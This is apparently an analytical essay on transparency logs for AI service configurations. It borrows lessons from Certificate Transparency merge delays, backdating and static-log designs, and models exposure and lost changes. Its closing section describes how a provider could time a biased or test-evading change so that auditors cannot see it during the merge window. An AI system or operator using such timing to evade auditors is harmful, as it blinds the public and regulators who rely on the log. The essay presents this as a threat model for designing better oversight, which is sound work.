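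Google had faced the same choice between lateness and refusing submissions. Hadfield (2016), in *Google Aviator incident under investigation*, reports that the merge delay of its Aviator log rose from the usual 1.5 hours or so to 26.2 hours in October 2016, after a few heavy users submitted certificates faster than the log could process them. Going by the entry numbers in his report, about 183,000 certificates were late. Laurie complained that an overloaded log could only fall behind or turn submissions away, and that Chrome's policy forbade both. Ryan Sleevi of Chrome replied that turning submissions away counted as downtime, which the policy allowed as long as the log was up 99% of the time.

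Sleevi also noted that the breach could have hidden a bad certificate for at most 2.2 extra hours. In the 2018 thread that Joyce started, Ayer proposed counting late merging as downtime, because both delay a certificate's arrival at monitors. His rule would allow an occasional slow day but not habitual lateness.

### Ayer and Boneff on proof of lateness

In May 2026 Ayer found entries whose timestamps implied a missed deadline in another log, which had applied for acceptance but had not yet received it. Its operator replied that it had never sent out promises for those entries, and Chrome's policy sets a deadline only for certificates "for which an SCT has been issued". Ayer had a checkpoint covering the entries and the timestamps inside them, but no signed promise to show.

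Ayer (2026) argues in *MMD Violations in Absence of SCT Signature* that this is enough. RFC 6962 defines the timestamp in an entry as the timestamp of the corresponding promise. He reasons that a log operator who signs a checkpoint over the entry has therefore asserted that the promise exists, whatever the operator later claims.

His other argument concerns backdating, which means giving a promise an earlier time than the time of submission. When Chrome loses confidence in an authority, it can still accept the authority's old certificates while refusing new ones. It treats a certificate as old if the earliest timestamp among its promises falls before a cutoff called SCTNotAfter. Suppose the cutoff is 1 June and the authority submits a new certificate on 10 June. If a cooperating log dates the promise 31 May, Chrome will accept the certificate.

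A monitor can catch backdating by comparing times. If an entry is dated 31 May but first appears under a checkpoint signed on 10 June, the log either merged it late or falsified the date, and both are breaches. The monitor doesn't need the signed promise itself, which it would probably never get. If it submitted the same certificate and asked for a promise, the log could give it an honestly dated one and send the false one only to the certificate authority. The comparison works only when the entry is backdated by more than the maximum merge delay, because a 20-hour gap in a log with a 24-hour limit looks like ordinary merging.

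Philippe Boneff replied in the same thread that the log in question merges each certificate before it sends out the promise, so the entry is already public by the time anyone holds the promise. If outsiders then cannot fetch the entry, he would treat that as an availability failure rather than a missed merge deadline. He agreed that a checkpoint commits the log to all the entries it covers, but did not think the same reasoning applied to their timestamps.

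As Boneff understood it, Ayer's evidence was two consecutive log entries, 58,472,861 and 58,472,862. The second had a timestamp more than one MMD earlier than the first, which suggested that a request had reached the server and then waited for longer than the MMD. Boneff asked whether Ayer had also seen a checkpoint that covered an entry nobody could fetch.

Boneff's distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect web users. If no promise left the log before the merge, no browser could have relied on one to accept an unmerged certificate. But outsiders have only the operator's word for that. Ayer's rule doesn't depend on the operator's word, though it would also count some harmless glitches as breaches. He did not want Chrome to reject the log over this incident, since the delay was short and the operator had already made changes. The exchange took place entirely on 14 May and did not settle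 the question.

### How certificates differ from configurations

A rule for AI services could copy the 24-hour limit, but that limit was based on features of certificates, most of which configuration changes don't share.

| | Certificate | Configuration change |
|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | One fixed file with an expiry date | One setting among many, in force until the provider changes it |
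| Time in use | Usually weeks or months | From hours to months |
| Who submits the entry | An authority, usually to logs that others run | The provider, possibly to its own log |
| Who receives the promise | Every browser that connects | The provider alone |
| What happens during a wait for the log | A site without a valid certificate is unusable | The old configuration can keep running |

The most important difference is how long certificates and changes to AI services last. Twenty-four hours is about 1% of the life of a 90-day certificate, so a domain owner who finds a bad certificate after a day can still ask the authority to revoke it and prevent almost three months of misuse. Anthropic's verbosity instruction lasted four days, so the same delay would take up a quarter of its life. xAI's unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 lasted less than 24 hours, so a log with this delay might not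 have shown the edit until xAI had withdrawn it, too late to warn anyone.

A certificate also includes its own end date, so monitors can learn from a single entry how long it can be in use. A prompt stays in force until the provider replaces it, so a configuration log needs another entry for the end of each change, and that entry can be late too. Order also matters more in a configuration log, because an investigator has to know the order in which the provider released the prompts to find out which one produced an answer. Certificates are largely independent of one another, so it hardly matters which of two comes first in the log. Boneff's pair of entries shows that position in a log can differ from order of arrival, which is another reason to include the release time in each configuration entry.

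Ordinary chat users also receive no promise. A browser can check a promise against the certificate that carries it. Even if the provider attached a promise to each answer, users could not compare it with the system prompt and thresholds that produced the answer, because those stay on the provider's servers. Users therefore cannot check the log the way Chrome does, by collecting promises from a sample of connections and checking later whether the log kept them.

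This strengthens Ayer's side of the argument about evidence. If a provider submits changes to its own log, every signed promise stays inside the company, so outsiders could not prove lateness under a rule that required one as evidence. Monitors would have to rely on entry timestamps and saved checkpoints. The provider would also have a motive to backdate entries, since doing so could make them appear to precede the release. With a 24-hour MMD, it could move a timestamp back by most of a day without leaving a suspicious gap.

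Certificate logs promise to add certificates later because certificates needed to be issued instantly. AI providers need that speed only in emergencies. A website whose certificate has expired has no valid one to use while it waits. An AI provider can usually keep running the old configuration, so a prompt edit that has been through several weeks of testing could wait a few more minutes or hours for the log. If the old configuration is doing harm, waiting prolongs the harm.

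Providers also don't need a one-day merge delay to handle volume. The Certificate Transparency log Sabre 2025h1 had more than 68 million entries when it fell behind in October 2024. By comparison, a log for a service updated at Claude Code's pace of about 15 releases in ten days would receive 150 entries a day, even if each release produced a hundred. An ordinary server could add each one to the tree as it arrived.

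A small log can also lose data or stop working, so it still needs copies in several places and time for repairs. A small operator may also be slower to notice problems. Even Sectigo, which runs several logs, had not noticed a breach 18 hours after an outside monitor saw it. But the need for repairs doesn't justify a 24-hour limit on days when nothing is broken. Aviator usually merged entries in about 1.5 hours, more than 22 hours before the deadline. A configuration log could have a much shorter deadline and a separate allowance for outages, along the lines of Ayer's 2018 proposal.

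The monitors' reason for wanting a short deadline applies even more strongly to AI services. In Certificate Transparency, a dishonest certificate authority needs a log's help to delay publication, and needs help from two or three logs to keep a certificate hidden from the public. An AI provider that runs its only log can hold back an embarrassing entry until the deadline without anyone's help.

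## Batching entries and merging before answering

Certificate Transparency logs of the original design return a signed promise to include a certificate before they merge it, so they need a merge deadline, such as 24 hours. Since 2024, log operators have been moving to a design that merges first. The certificate authority waits about a second while the log adds the certificate to its tree and publishes a new checkpoint. Only then does the log return the signed promise.

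### How long a batch makes entries wait

Publishing a new checkpoint for every entry would require a signature and several storage writes each time, and monitors would then have to download whatever had changed. Cloudflare (2025), a network company that runs several logs, reports ten or more storage writes for each update of the tree. One of its older logs receives about 70 submissions a second, so updating the tree for each one would take at least 700 writes a second. A single update for all 70 would take about ten.

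Logs therefore collect entries for a fixed time, the batching interval B, and add them to the tree together. An entry that arrives t seconds after the last batch closed waits B − t seconds for the next one. If entries arrive evenly over time, every value of t between 0 and B is equally likely, so the average wait is

mean wait = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ (B − t) dt = B/2

An entry that has just missed a batch waits the longest, for a time B. Signing and storage take a further time P, so the total delay is B/2 + P on average and B + P at most.

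| Batching interval | Mean wait | Longest wait | Checkpoints a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 1 second | 86,400 |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 8,640 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 1,440 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 24 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 1 |

The mean wait of half an interval assumes that providers don't time their submissions. A provider that knew when its log closed each batch could submit every embarrassing change just afterwards, so that each waited almost a full interval. The extra delay over the mean would be about half a second with a one-second interval and 12 hours with a daily one.

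The formula also assumes that each batch can take every waiting entry. Trillian, the Google software behind many older logs, has one setting for the interval and another for the largest batch. System Transparency points out that together these limit how fast a log can add entries. Suppose a log adds at most 1,000 entries every 10 seconds, or 100 a second, and 120 arrive each second. The queue grows by 20 entries a second, so after an hour it holds 72,000 and a new entry waits 12 minutes. If the log has already signed promises for everything in the queue, it will eventually miss its deadline, as Aviator and Sabre 2025h1 did.

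### Sunlight's write path

Valsorda designed the best-known log software that merges first, Sunlight, with the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. He announced it in March 2024. One program on one server handles all submissions to a Sunlight log, in these steps:

1. The program checks the certificate's chain of signatures and looks up whether the log already has the certificate. If it does, the program returns the existing promise.
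2. If the certificate is new, the program puts it in a pool and leaves the authority's request open.
3. Once a second, the program empties the pool and gives each entry the next free position in the log.
4. It writes the new entries and hashes to storage as "tiles", which are files that hold up to 256 items each.
5. It replaces the old checkpoint with one that covers the new entries.
6. It answers all the waiting requests. Each answer is a signed promise that includes the entry's position.

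The program replaces the checkpoint using compare-and-swap, an operation in which the storage system writes the checkpoint for, say, 1,046 entries only if the checkpoint for 1,000 entries is still there. If someone has accidentally started a second copy of the program and it has already extended the log, the swap fails, so the log cannot end up with two conflicting trees. With its older software, Let's Encrypt ran several servers that had to elect a leader before any of them could write. An update in August 2024 added a two-step commit to Sunlight. Valsorda (2024), in *Static CT API v1.0.0-rc.1 and Sunlight v0.3.1*, expected this commit to cope better with misbehaving storage.

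Valsorda (2024) states in *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API* that a submission takes about 700 milliseconds on average and 1.5 seconds at most. With a batching interval B of one second, batching accounts for 500 milliseconds of the average and one second of the maximum. Processing takes the remaining time, roughly 200 milliseconds on average and up to 500 milliseconds in the worst case.

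Merging before answering helps most when something breaks. If a Sunlight server crashes with entries in its pool, the waiting authorities get no promise and can submit to another log. A log of the older design may crash after signing promises for entries it has yet to merge. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* mentions several incidents and near-misses of this kind. An overloaded Sunlight log may reject submissions, but no website gets a certificate that relies on a broken promise.

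Sunlight also changed how monitors read a log. A full tile never changes, so monitors can fetch it from ordinary file storage or a nearby cache, and the log's server doesn't have to compute anything for them. This format became a published specification, the Static Certificate Transparency API, which other software also implements. Logs that use it are often called static logs.

In Cloudflare's version, Azul, the one-second timer that started each batch often ran several seconds late because a single-threaded program had to receive the submissions, build the tree and write to storage. The log could add only 20 to 30 entries a second. Cloudflare then put several smaller programs in front of it to collect submissions and pass them on in groups. After that, the log handled more than 500 submissions a second and usually answered each within one or two seconds.

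Let's Encrypt ran three Sunlight logs for a year and submitted every certificate it issued to them. In 2024 it was issuing over four million certificates a day, or about 46 a second, which was most of the world's publicly trusted certificates. One server handled the writing for each log, and Let's Encrypt reports high availability but gives no figure. Browsers did not yet accept promises from these logs, so a failure would not have stopped anyone from getting a certificate. The trial is good evidence about speed and volume, but weaker evidence about how the logs would perform when other authorities depended on them.

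Let's Encrypt was convinced enough to shut down its older logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, set 30 November 2025 as the last day for new entries and 28 February 2026 as the shutdown date. His two reasons were missed merge deadlines and the old logs' cloud bills, which were approaching a million dollars a year. Valsorda put the cost of his own Sunlight log at about $10,000 a year.

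### Position and publication

Every promise from a static log has to include the entry's position, so the log must order its entries before it answers. Once it has ordered them, it may as well merge them. In March 2025 Luke Valenta, an engineer at Cloudflare, asked whether this meant that a static log's maximum merge delay had to be zero.

A log can reserve a position for an entry without publishing anything. Matthew McPherrin of Let's Encrypt said that a log could assign the position, send the promise, and write the tiles and checkpoint later. Sunlight's designers chose to make it wait for publication before sending the promise, so that it could never miss a merge deadline. DeBlasio added that even after a log publishes a checkpoint, caches and network delays can keep outsiders from seeing it for a while.

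Tessera, Google's successor to Trillian, gives an entry a position, merges it into the tree, and publishes a checkpoint on a timer, all in separate steps. According to the source file *append_lifecycle.go*, Tessera by default closes a batch after 256 entries or 250 milliseconds and publishes a checkpoint every 10 seconds. An entry can therefore have a position within a quarter of a second and wait another 10 seconds for a checkpoint that covers it. An operator who wants to merge before answering has to make the program wait for that checkpoint, or shorten the checkpoint interval.

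Sigstore, a service for signing open-source software, built the first version of its Rekor log on Trillian, according to Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*. Rekor v2 uses Tessera and holds each request until it can return an inclusion proof and a checkpoint, so software developers get evidence that the log has merged their entry rather than a promise that it will.

An AI provider should wait until an entry is published in its configuration log before releasing the change. If its release system goes ahead as soon as the log assigns the entry a position, users may get the new prompt before outsiders can read the entry, and a log failure at that moment could leave the entry unpublished. A checkpoint with an inclusion proof is better evidence than a position, but the provider should also fetch the checkpoint and proof from the public address, as a monitor would, to confirm that outsiders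 can get them.

### Chrome's limit of one minute

In October 2024, DeBlasio announced in *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs in Chrome* that Chrome would consider static logs that did not wait for publication only if their maximum merge delay was 10 seconds or less.

Adit Sachde objected that this would waste bandwidth on quieter logs. He gave the example of a log that receives 15 certificates a second, about a fifth of the rate at which authorities were then issuing them. In 10 seconds it collects 150 entries, too few to fill a 256-entry tile, so the log has to publish a partial tile to meet its deadline. A monitor that follows the log closely downloads the partial tile and later the full one, which repeats the same entries. Partial tiles are half full on average, so compared with waiting for full tiles, the monitor makes twice as many requests and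 downloads 50% more data.

At 15 entries a second, a tile fills in about 17 seconds. If the limit is longer than that, the log could sign only checkpoints that end on a full tile. Sachde suggested 60 seconds, because monitors rarely check a log more than once a minute.

Boneff answered that most logs browsers accepted were busy enough to fill a tile within 10 seconds. He agreed that quieter logs would have the problem, and proposed that the specification advise monitors to wait for full tiles.

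DeBlasio said he liked a short limit because fewer entries could be lost or temporarily go missing if a log suddenly stopped publishing checkpoints. By Sachde's figures, up to 150 entries would be at risk with a 10-second limit and up to 900 with a 60-second limit. This risk mainly affects logs that answer before they publish. With a Sunlight log, the authorities that submitted those entries would still be waiting for an answer and would know they had to try another log.

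DeBlasio, speaking for himself and not for Chrome, suggested a compromise. A log would publish each tile as soon as it was full, and a partial tile only when the deadline required it. No more than 255 entries could then stay unpublished for long, however busy the log was. He would be comfortable with a deadline of 60 seconds.

Chrome adopted the one-minute limit in February 2025. DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, gave the reason as faster detection of certificates and set no limit on outstanding entries. Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* still had the one-minute limit in March 2026, as did Apple's rules in September 2026.

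At first, Chrome also required every certificate to have at least one promise from a log of the original design, in case the new software failed. By November 2025, Chrome had accepted static logs from three operators, who ran two different programs between them, and DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping the requirement in *Discussion: removal of one-6962-log requirement*. By June 2026, Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* no longer included it, so a certificate can now depend entirely on static logs.

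People may react to a breach much more slowly than the limit suggests. Chrome's monitoring system checks logs in near real time, but the team aims to respond within 24 hours (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). A log could miss a one-minute deadline all day before anyone on the Chrome team wrote to its operator.

### Can a log with one server stay up?

When Valsorda announced Sunlight, Laurie liked the design but warned that it made logs less available for writing. Sunlight has one server per log, so if that server goes down, nobody can add an entry until the operator restores it. A log that shares the work among several servers can keep accepting submissions when one fails. Laurie thought that certificates should probably have promises from more logs to make up for this weakness in Sunlight.

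He also doubted that Sunlight had solved the hard problem of storing data reliably. It leaves that problem to large cloud storage services, and if many logs use the same service, one outage could stop them all. McPherrin said this risk already existed, since the logs of Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and TrustAsia all appeared to run on Amazon's cloud.

Valsorda accepted that a single server could not match the uptime of a well-run group of servers, but argued that this didn't matter much because an authority that cannot reach one log can submit to another. Certificates need promises from several logs in case a browser stops trusting one of them, not to guard against outages, and he saw no reason why browsers should stop trusting Sunlight logs more often than others. The browsers' rules require 99% availability, which allows about 22 hours of downtime over three months, far more than it takes to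 restart or move one server. He suspected that groups of servers have fewer short outages but more long ones, because they are harder to restart.

McPherrin added that monitors can keep reading tiles from storage while the server is down. Laurie objected that without the server, "this is not a log, it's a record of an ex-log". He agreed with Valsorda about long outages in complicated systems, but said he had seen no measurements of how reliable the storage services were.

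Let's Encrypt's year of operation supports Valsorda's view of ordinary reliability. It doesn't settle Laurie's point about shared storage, because three logs run by one organisation are a poor test of whether logs fail together.

Valsorda's argument depends on having a choice of logs, which a provider with a single configuration log would not have. If that log only just met the 99% standard, it could be unable to accept entries for 22 hours in three months, and an outage could delay an urgent fix. If two logs were each available 99% of the time and failed independently, both would be down at once for 0.01% of the time, or about 13 minutes in three months. They would need different operators and storage services to fail independently, since a shared cloud outage would stop both.

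### Waiting for witnesses

The latency figures for Sunlight don't include witnesses, the outside parties that countersign checkpoints. A log can publish an entry first and add countersignatures later, but users who require countersignatures cannot rely on the entry until those arrive. If the log waits for them before it answers, each submission takes longer.

Sigsum, a project that runs public logs of software signatures, planned to accept this delay. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Witnessing for high-traffic log* described the plan in early 2024. Every 5 to 10 seconds, the log would pick its current checkpoint, collect as many countersignatures as it could, publish the result and start again. If the log does this every B seconds and witnesses take W seconds to respond, an entry waits about B/2 + W seconds on average and B + W at most, plus processing time. With B = 10 and W =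 2, that is 7 seconds on average and 12 at most.

The length of W depends on how many witnesses must countersign. Suppose a log has five witnesses, of which four respond after 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 2 seconds and the fifth is offline. The log waits half a second if it needs three countersignatures and two seconds if it needs four. If it needs all five, it cannot finish until the fifth witness is back online and responds.

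A witness may also check and record a checkpoint but respond after the log's timeout. The log's record of that witness is then one step behind, and the log has to make an extra request to correct it. This takes little time, but the log has to keep track of each witness separately.

### Certificates that begin as log entries

Now that logs can merge an entry in about a second, engineers at Google, Apple, Cloudflare and Valsorda's company Geomys have revived the abandoned plan to put an inclusion proof in every certificate. They describe their proposal in *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard updated in July 2026.

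Today an authority signs a certificate and sends it to logs that other organisations often run. Under the draft, the authority runs its own log, and adding an entry to it is how the authority issues the certificate:

1. A website requests a certificate, and the authority checks that the requester controls the domain.
2. The authority adds an entry to its log and signs a checkpoint.
3. It sends the new state of the log to outside cosigners, which check that the log has only grown. Some of them also keep a full copy.
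4. The authority combines the certificate's contents, an inclusion proof and the signatures, and gives the result to the website.

The website has no usable certificate until the log has merged the entry and enough cosigners have signed, so no one has to promise to merge the entry later, and there is no merge delay after issuance. Instead, the authority has to wait before issuing the certificate, and it cannot issue certificates if its log or too many cosigners fail.

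After a further delay, the website can get a second, smaller certificate for the same entry. The authority periodically marks a size of its log as a "landmark", and browsers download the matching hashes in the background. A browser that has these hashes needs only a short inclusion proof and no signatures. Other browsers get the larger certificate, so no website has to wait for a landmark to go online.

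The draft is mainly a response to the large size of signatures that can resist quantum computers. One of the smaller standard kinds takes 2,420 bytes, so a certificate with its authority's signature and two signed log promises would need 7,260 bytes for signatures alone. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a Chrome programme for quantum-safe certificates and noted that the IETF had recently set up a working group on the problem. The draft may still change before it becomes a standard.

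An AI provider that runs its own configuration log would be in a similar position to the authority in this draft. An ordinary witness can countersign the provider's checkpoint without receiving the entries. If a cosigner signs only after receiving a full copy, and keeps that copy, outsiders can read the entries even if the provider's server stops responding. A provider that needs evidence of publication should therefore wait for a countersignature from a cosigner that keeps a full copy.

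### Batching in a small configuration log

A configuration log handles far fewer entries than any of these certificate logs. At 5,000 entries a day, one arrives every 17 seconds on average, and if they arrive at random, about 94% of one-second batches are empty. The log could start a new update as soon as an entry arrived. With ten storage writes per update, it would make 50,000 writes a day, or less than one a second. If a big release produced a hundred entries at once, the log could put them all under one checkpoint.

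Without a batching interval, the B/2 term disappears and an entry waits only for processing and witnesses. If processing takes 0.2 seconds and witnesses respond in two seconds, the provider would have a countersigned checkpoint in a little over two seconds. Even on Sigsum's slower schedule, the wait would be around 12 seconds, so a one-minute limit would leave plenty of time for retries.

Sachde's objection applies more strongly to a small log, but the extra bandwidth is still small. With 50 entries a day, a tile takes five days to fill, so the log cannot wait for full tiles. Almost every checkpoint will end in a partial tile, and a monitor will download the same entries many times. If a log adds 5,000 one-kilobyte entries a day and a monitor checks it every minute, the monitor downloads an average of 128 entries nearly 1,400 times, or about 180 megabytes a day, to get 5 megabytes of new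 entries. An ordinary internet connection can download that in a minute or so. Full system prompts could be much larger than a kilobyte, but the provider can log their hashes and store the text in separate files.

A log with no new entries also has to keep signing fresh checkpoints. In an exchange about one of his retired logs, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (Ayer and Valsorda, 2026), Valsorda argued that letting checkpoints go stale is as much a violation as being offline. With a one-minute limit, the log must sign at least 1,440 checkpoints a day. Signing them takes very little computation, and it lets a monitor tell within about a minute whether the log has broken or just has no new entries.

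A short limit also leaves a provider less room to backdate entries, because a monitor that saves every checkpoint can treat any gap of more than a minute as a breach.

A log might then publish an entry in two or three seconds, while a monitor that checks every minute would find it 30 seconds later on average. If the log took a few more seconds to gather more countersignatures, the monitor would find the entry only slightly later.

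A faster log cannot make up for late submission. In the earlier malware classifier example, a log that merged in seconds would have cut logging latency only from 71 hours to 53, because the provider took 53 hours to submit the entry. If the provider had submitted the entry on approval, outsiders could have read it almost an hour before the first user got the new threshold.

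## How much unlogged behaviour reaches users

Two providers can take equally long to log a change and still affect very different numbers of people in the meantime, because one switches its whole service at once and the other starts with a hundredth of its traffic. To compare them, we can count the requests that the new configuration answers before outsiders can see its entry. This count is the exposure:

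exposure = ∫₀ᵂ r(t) s(t) dt

Exposure is the number of requests per second at time t, r(t), times the share of them that the new configuration answers, s(t), added up over every second of the unlogged window. The window's length, W, equals the logging latency D unless the provider withdraws the change sooner. The request rates, lifetimes and rollout schedules in the examples below are illustrative and don't describe any real service.

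### Immediate and gradual releases

If the provider moves all its traffic at once, s is 1 throughout and the exposure is rD. At 1,000 requests a second and a latency of 60 seconds, that is 60,000 requests.

Now suppose the provider increases the share steadily from zero to 100% over a time T. After t seconds the share is t/T, so for a latency no longer than T,

exposure = r ∫₀ᴰ (t/T) dt = rD²/(2T)

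With a one-hour rollout and the same 60-second latency, this gives 1,000 × 60² / (2 × 3,600) = 500 requests. If the latency D is longer than the rollout time T, the exposure is r(D − T/2) requests, where r is the request rate.

| Logging latency | Immediate push | One-hour rollout | One-day rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60,000 | 500 | 21 |
| 1 hour | 3.6 million | 1.8 million | 75,000 |
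| 24 hours | 86.4 million | 84.6 million | 43.2 million |

Gradual release reduces exposure much more when the log is fast. With a one-minute latency, the one-hour rollout cuts exposure by a factor of 120. With a 24-hour latency, it cuts exposure by only 2%, because the new configuration receives all the traffic for the remaining 23 hours.

In the earlier malware classifier example, the rollout took six hours and the latency was 71 hours. At 1,000 requests a second and with a steady rollout, the exposure equals 68 hours of full traffic, or about 245 million requests. Submitting the log entry when the change was approved would have cut the latency to 17 hours and the exposure to about 50 million requests. Most of these requests would have received the same answer under either threshold. If one request in 10,000 scores between 0.70 and 0.80, the unlogged change produces about 24,500 new refusals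 with the 71-hour latency and about 5,000 with the 17-hour latency.

### Rollouts that pause

Large software companies usually expand a release in steps. AWS's *Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends waves of increasing size, and each wave starts with a single "box", such as one server. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, which quotes Amazon's own description, a typical release pauses for an hour or more after each single-box deployment. The first regional wave is followed by a pause of 12 hours or more, and each later wave by a shorter one, with a minimum of two to four hours. The pause can also depend on traffic, for example lasting until the new code has handled 100 requests of a certain type.

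The table compares a steady 16-hour rollout with one that pauses at 1% of traffic for an hour, 10% for the next 12 hours, and 50% for three hours before reaching everyone. Both cases again assume 1,000 requests a second.

| Logging latency | Rollout in steps | Steady rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 600 | 31 |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 112,500 |
| 13 hours | 4.4 million | 19 million |
| 24 hours | 38.6 million | 57.6 million |

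The stepped release does worse at one minute because it starts at 1%, while the steady one starts from zero. It does better at the longer latencies because the new configuration's share of traffic stays low during the pauses. If the entry becomes visible within the first hour, 99% of traffic is still on the old configuration when outsiders learn of the change.

Providers that release often can't pause for so long. Google's *Canarying Releases* says that a team that deploys 20 times a day needs a much shorter canary stage than one that deploys weekly, and strongly advises running one canary at a time. If 20 canaries run one after another in a day, each can last 72 minutes on average. That is ample time for an entry to appear in a log with a one-minute delay, but with a 24-hour delay all 20 changes could finish their canary stages before the first entry appeared.

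Google uses a similar calculation for faults. If a new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of traffic, the overall error rate is 1%. Google acknowledges that this simple model assumes uniform load, as do the tables above. It also explains in the guide that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, which gives engineers a reason to release at busy times. If traffic at that hour is twice the daily average, exposure is twice what it would be under uniform load.

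Small canary groups also make it harder for outsiders to test a change. If the provider assigns 1% of requests at random to the new configuration, a tester needs about 300 requests to have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. If the provider assigns accounts rather than requests, the tester needs about 300 accounts.

Exposure is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose 1% of requests get a faulty configuration and each user makes 20 requests. If requests are assigned at random, about 18% of users encounter the fault, most of them only once, and they can probably ignore one bad answer. If whole accounts are assigned, exposure is the same, but 1% of users encounter the fault 20 times in a row and may spend a whole working day on bad code. Anthropic's misrouted requests of 2025 were closer to the second pattern, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Harm also depends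 on what the requests contain. If an unlogged change affects a filter against weapons content, 500 requests could all be harmless, or one of them could do more damage than all the refusals in the malware example.

### Changes that end before their entry appears

Many changes end before the full logging delay has passed. A routing error on 14 December 2025 lasted 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). That error dropped requests and didn't alter answers, but a prompt edit that lasted as long would have ended well within a 24-hour delay.

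To estimate how common this is, we need an assumption about lifetimes. The simplest is that a provider is equally likely to withdraw a change at any moment, however long it has been in force. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution. If the mean lifetime is L, the chance that a change lasts longer than D is e^(−D/L), so the share that ends before the entry becomes visible is

1 − e^(−D/L)

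Cho and Garcia-Molina's *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* uses the same expression for the chance that a web page has changed since a search engine last copied it.

| Mean lifetime | 1-minute latency | 1-hour latency | 24-hour latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 6 hours | 0.3% | 15% | 98% |
| 4 days | 0.02% | 1% | 22% |
| 30 days | 0.002% | 0.1% | 3% |

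If pushes are immediate and traffic is constant, these percentages also give the share of requests that go unlogged. A change with mean lifetime L answers rL requests on average, of which rL(1 − e^(−D/L)) come before the entry is visible. If changes last six hours on average and the latency is 24 hours, users receive 98% of the answers those changes produce before anyone can read about the change.

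The formula's weak point is that it uses a single mean lifetime for all changes. A provider keeps most prompt edits for weeks but withdraws a bad one within hours. Suppose nine in ten changes have a mean lifetime of 30 days and the rest have a mean of one hour. The overall mean is then 27 days, and with a one-hour latency the formula predicts that 0.15% of changes end before they appear in the log. The correct figure is 6.4%, about 40 times as many. Nearly all of these unseen changes are short-lived ones, which presumably include most of the mistakes. A provider that reported only the average lifetime of its changes would therefore make its log look much more useful than it was.

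### Late entries and lost entries

In the cases discussed so far, every change eventually received an entry, but a snapshot log can miss a change altogether. If a provider edits a prompt at 12:10 and restores it at 12:40, the hourly snapshots at 12:00 and 13:00 are identical, and a reader can't tell from them that the prompt changed.

Suppose changes to one prompt arrive at random at an average rate k, each replacing the one before, and the log takes a snapshot every B. A change made u hours before the next snapshot appears in it only if no other change arrives during those u hours, which has probability e^(−ku). Since u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to B, the average chance of appearing is (1 − e^(−kB))/(kB), and the lost share is

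1 − (1 − e^(−kB))/(kB)

Cho and Garcia-Molina derive the same fraction in their work on web crawlers, where it is the share of time that a copy of a page is up to date if the crawler revisits the page at fixed intervals.

| Changes a day to one prompt | Daily snapshots | Hourly snapshots | One-minute snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% lost | 2% lost | 0.03% lost |
| 20 | 95% lost | 32% lost | 0.7% lost |

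At Claude Code's pace of about three releases every two days, daily snapshots would lose 48% of the versions.

How much a daily snapshot misses depends on whether the changes overwrite one another. If a provider changes 20 different settings once a day each, the 37% figure applies to each setting, because an edit to a threshold doesn't erase an edit to the prompt. But the snapshot would still miss about 95% of the combinations of settings that users encountered, and an investigator needs the combination to explain a particular answer.

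A log of every change with a daily checkpoint eventually publishes the changes that a daily snapshot misses, but only after they have ended. If changes last six hours on average and the provider submits them as it releases them, about 75% end before the next checkpoint. This is lower than the 98% above because the average wait for a daily checkpoint is 12 hours, not 24.

Internet domain names provide good evidence that this difference matters. A zone file lists the domains in use under an ending such as .com, and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, gives researchers daily copies for many endings. In *DarkDNS*, Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues (2024) looked for domains that had a certificate in the Certificate Transparency logs but never appeared in a daily file. From November 2023 to January 2024 they found 68,042, about 1% of the new domains they saw in the logs. Registration records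 confirmed 42,358 of them, and over half of the domains whose lifetimes the researchers could measure had disappeared within six hours.

The true number is higher, because this method finds only domains with certificates. It found only a third of the short-lived domains in the complete records of a European country's registry. Another 2.5% of new domains changed name servers, the machines that direct visitors to the right address, within their first day, and a daily file could miss those changes too.

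Sommese and colleagues think the one per cent of domains missing from the daily files were most likely short-lived because of fraud or abuse, since companies that sell domains delete them when they detect either. They also cite a 2020 finding that the average phishing campaign lasts 21 hours from its start to its last victim. The daily files are therefore worst at capturing the domains that security researchers most want to see. The certificate logs keep an entry for every certificate, so they still had a trace of these domains after they were gone. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) still lists the gap in zone files as a limit of its data and relies on certificate logs to find new domains.

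AI configurations probably have a similar bias, because a provider that discovers an embarrassing change will want to remove it fast.

The snapshot formula also assumes that changes arrive independently. Cho and Garcia-Molina found that this described web pages well, using data from 270 sites over four months. It fits a company in a crisis less well, because one failed edit leads to a fix, which then needs its own fix, as at xAI in July 2025. If the 20 changes all fall within two hours, hourly snapshots miss about 90% of them instead of 32%, and one-minute snapshots miss 8% instead of 0.7%. A snapshot interval that seems adequate for an average day can therefore miss too many changes during a crisis that people later want to investigate.

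### Brief changes made on purpose

A provider that knows the maximum merge delay can make a change and reverse it before the change appears in the log. Suppose a provider wants its chatbot to favour one side in the last 20 hours before a vote, and its log has a 24-hour maximum merge delay. The provider submits the entry when it releases the biased prompt, restores the old prompt 20 hours later, and merges the entry four hours after that, just within the limit. It has followed the log's rules and every change has an entry, but nobody outside could have read about the biased prompt while it was in use. A provider could use the same method to run a more cautious model on the day it expects a regulator to test it.

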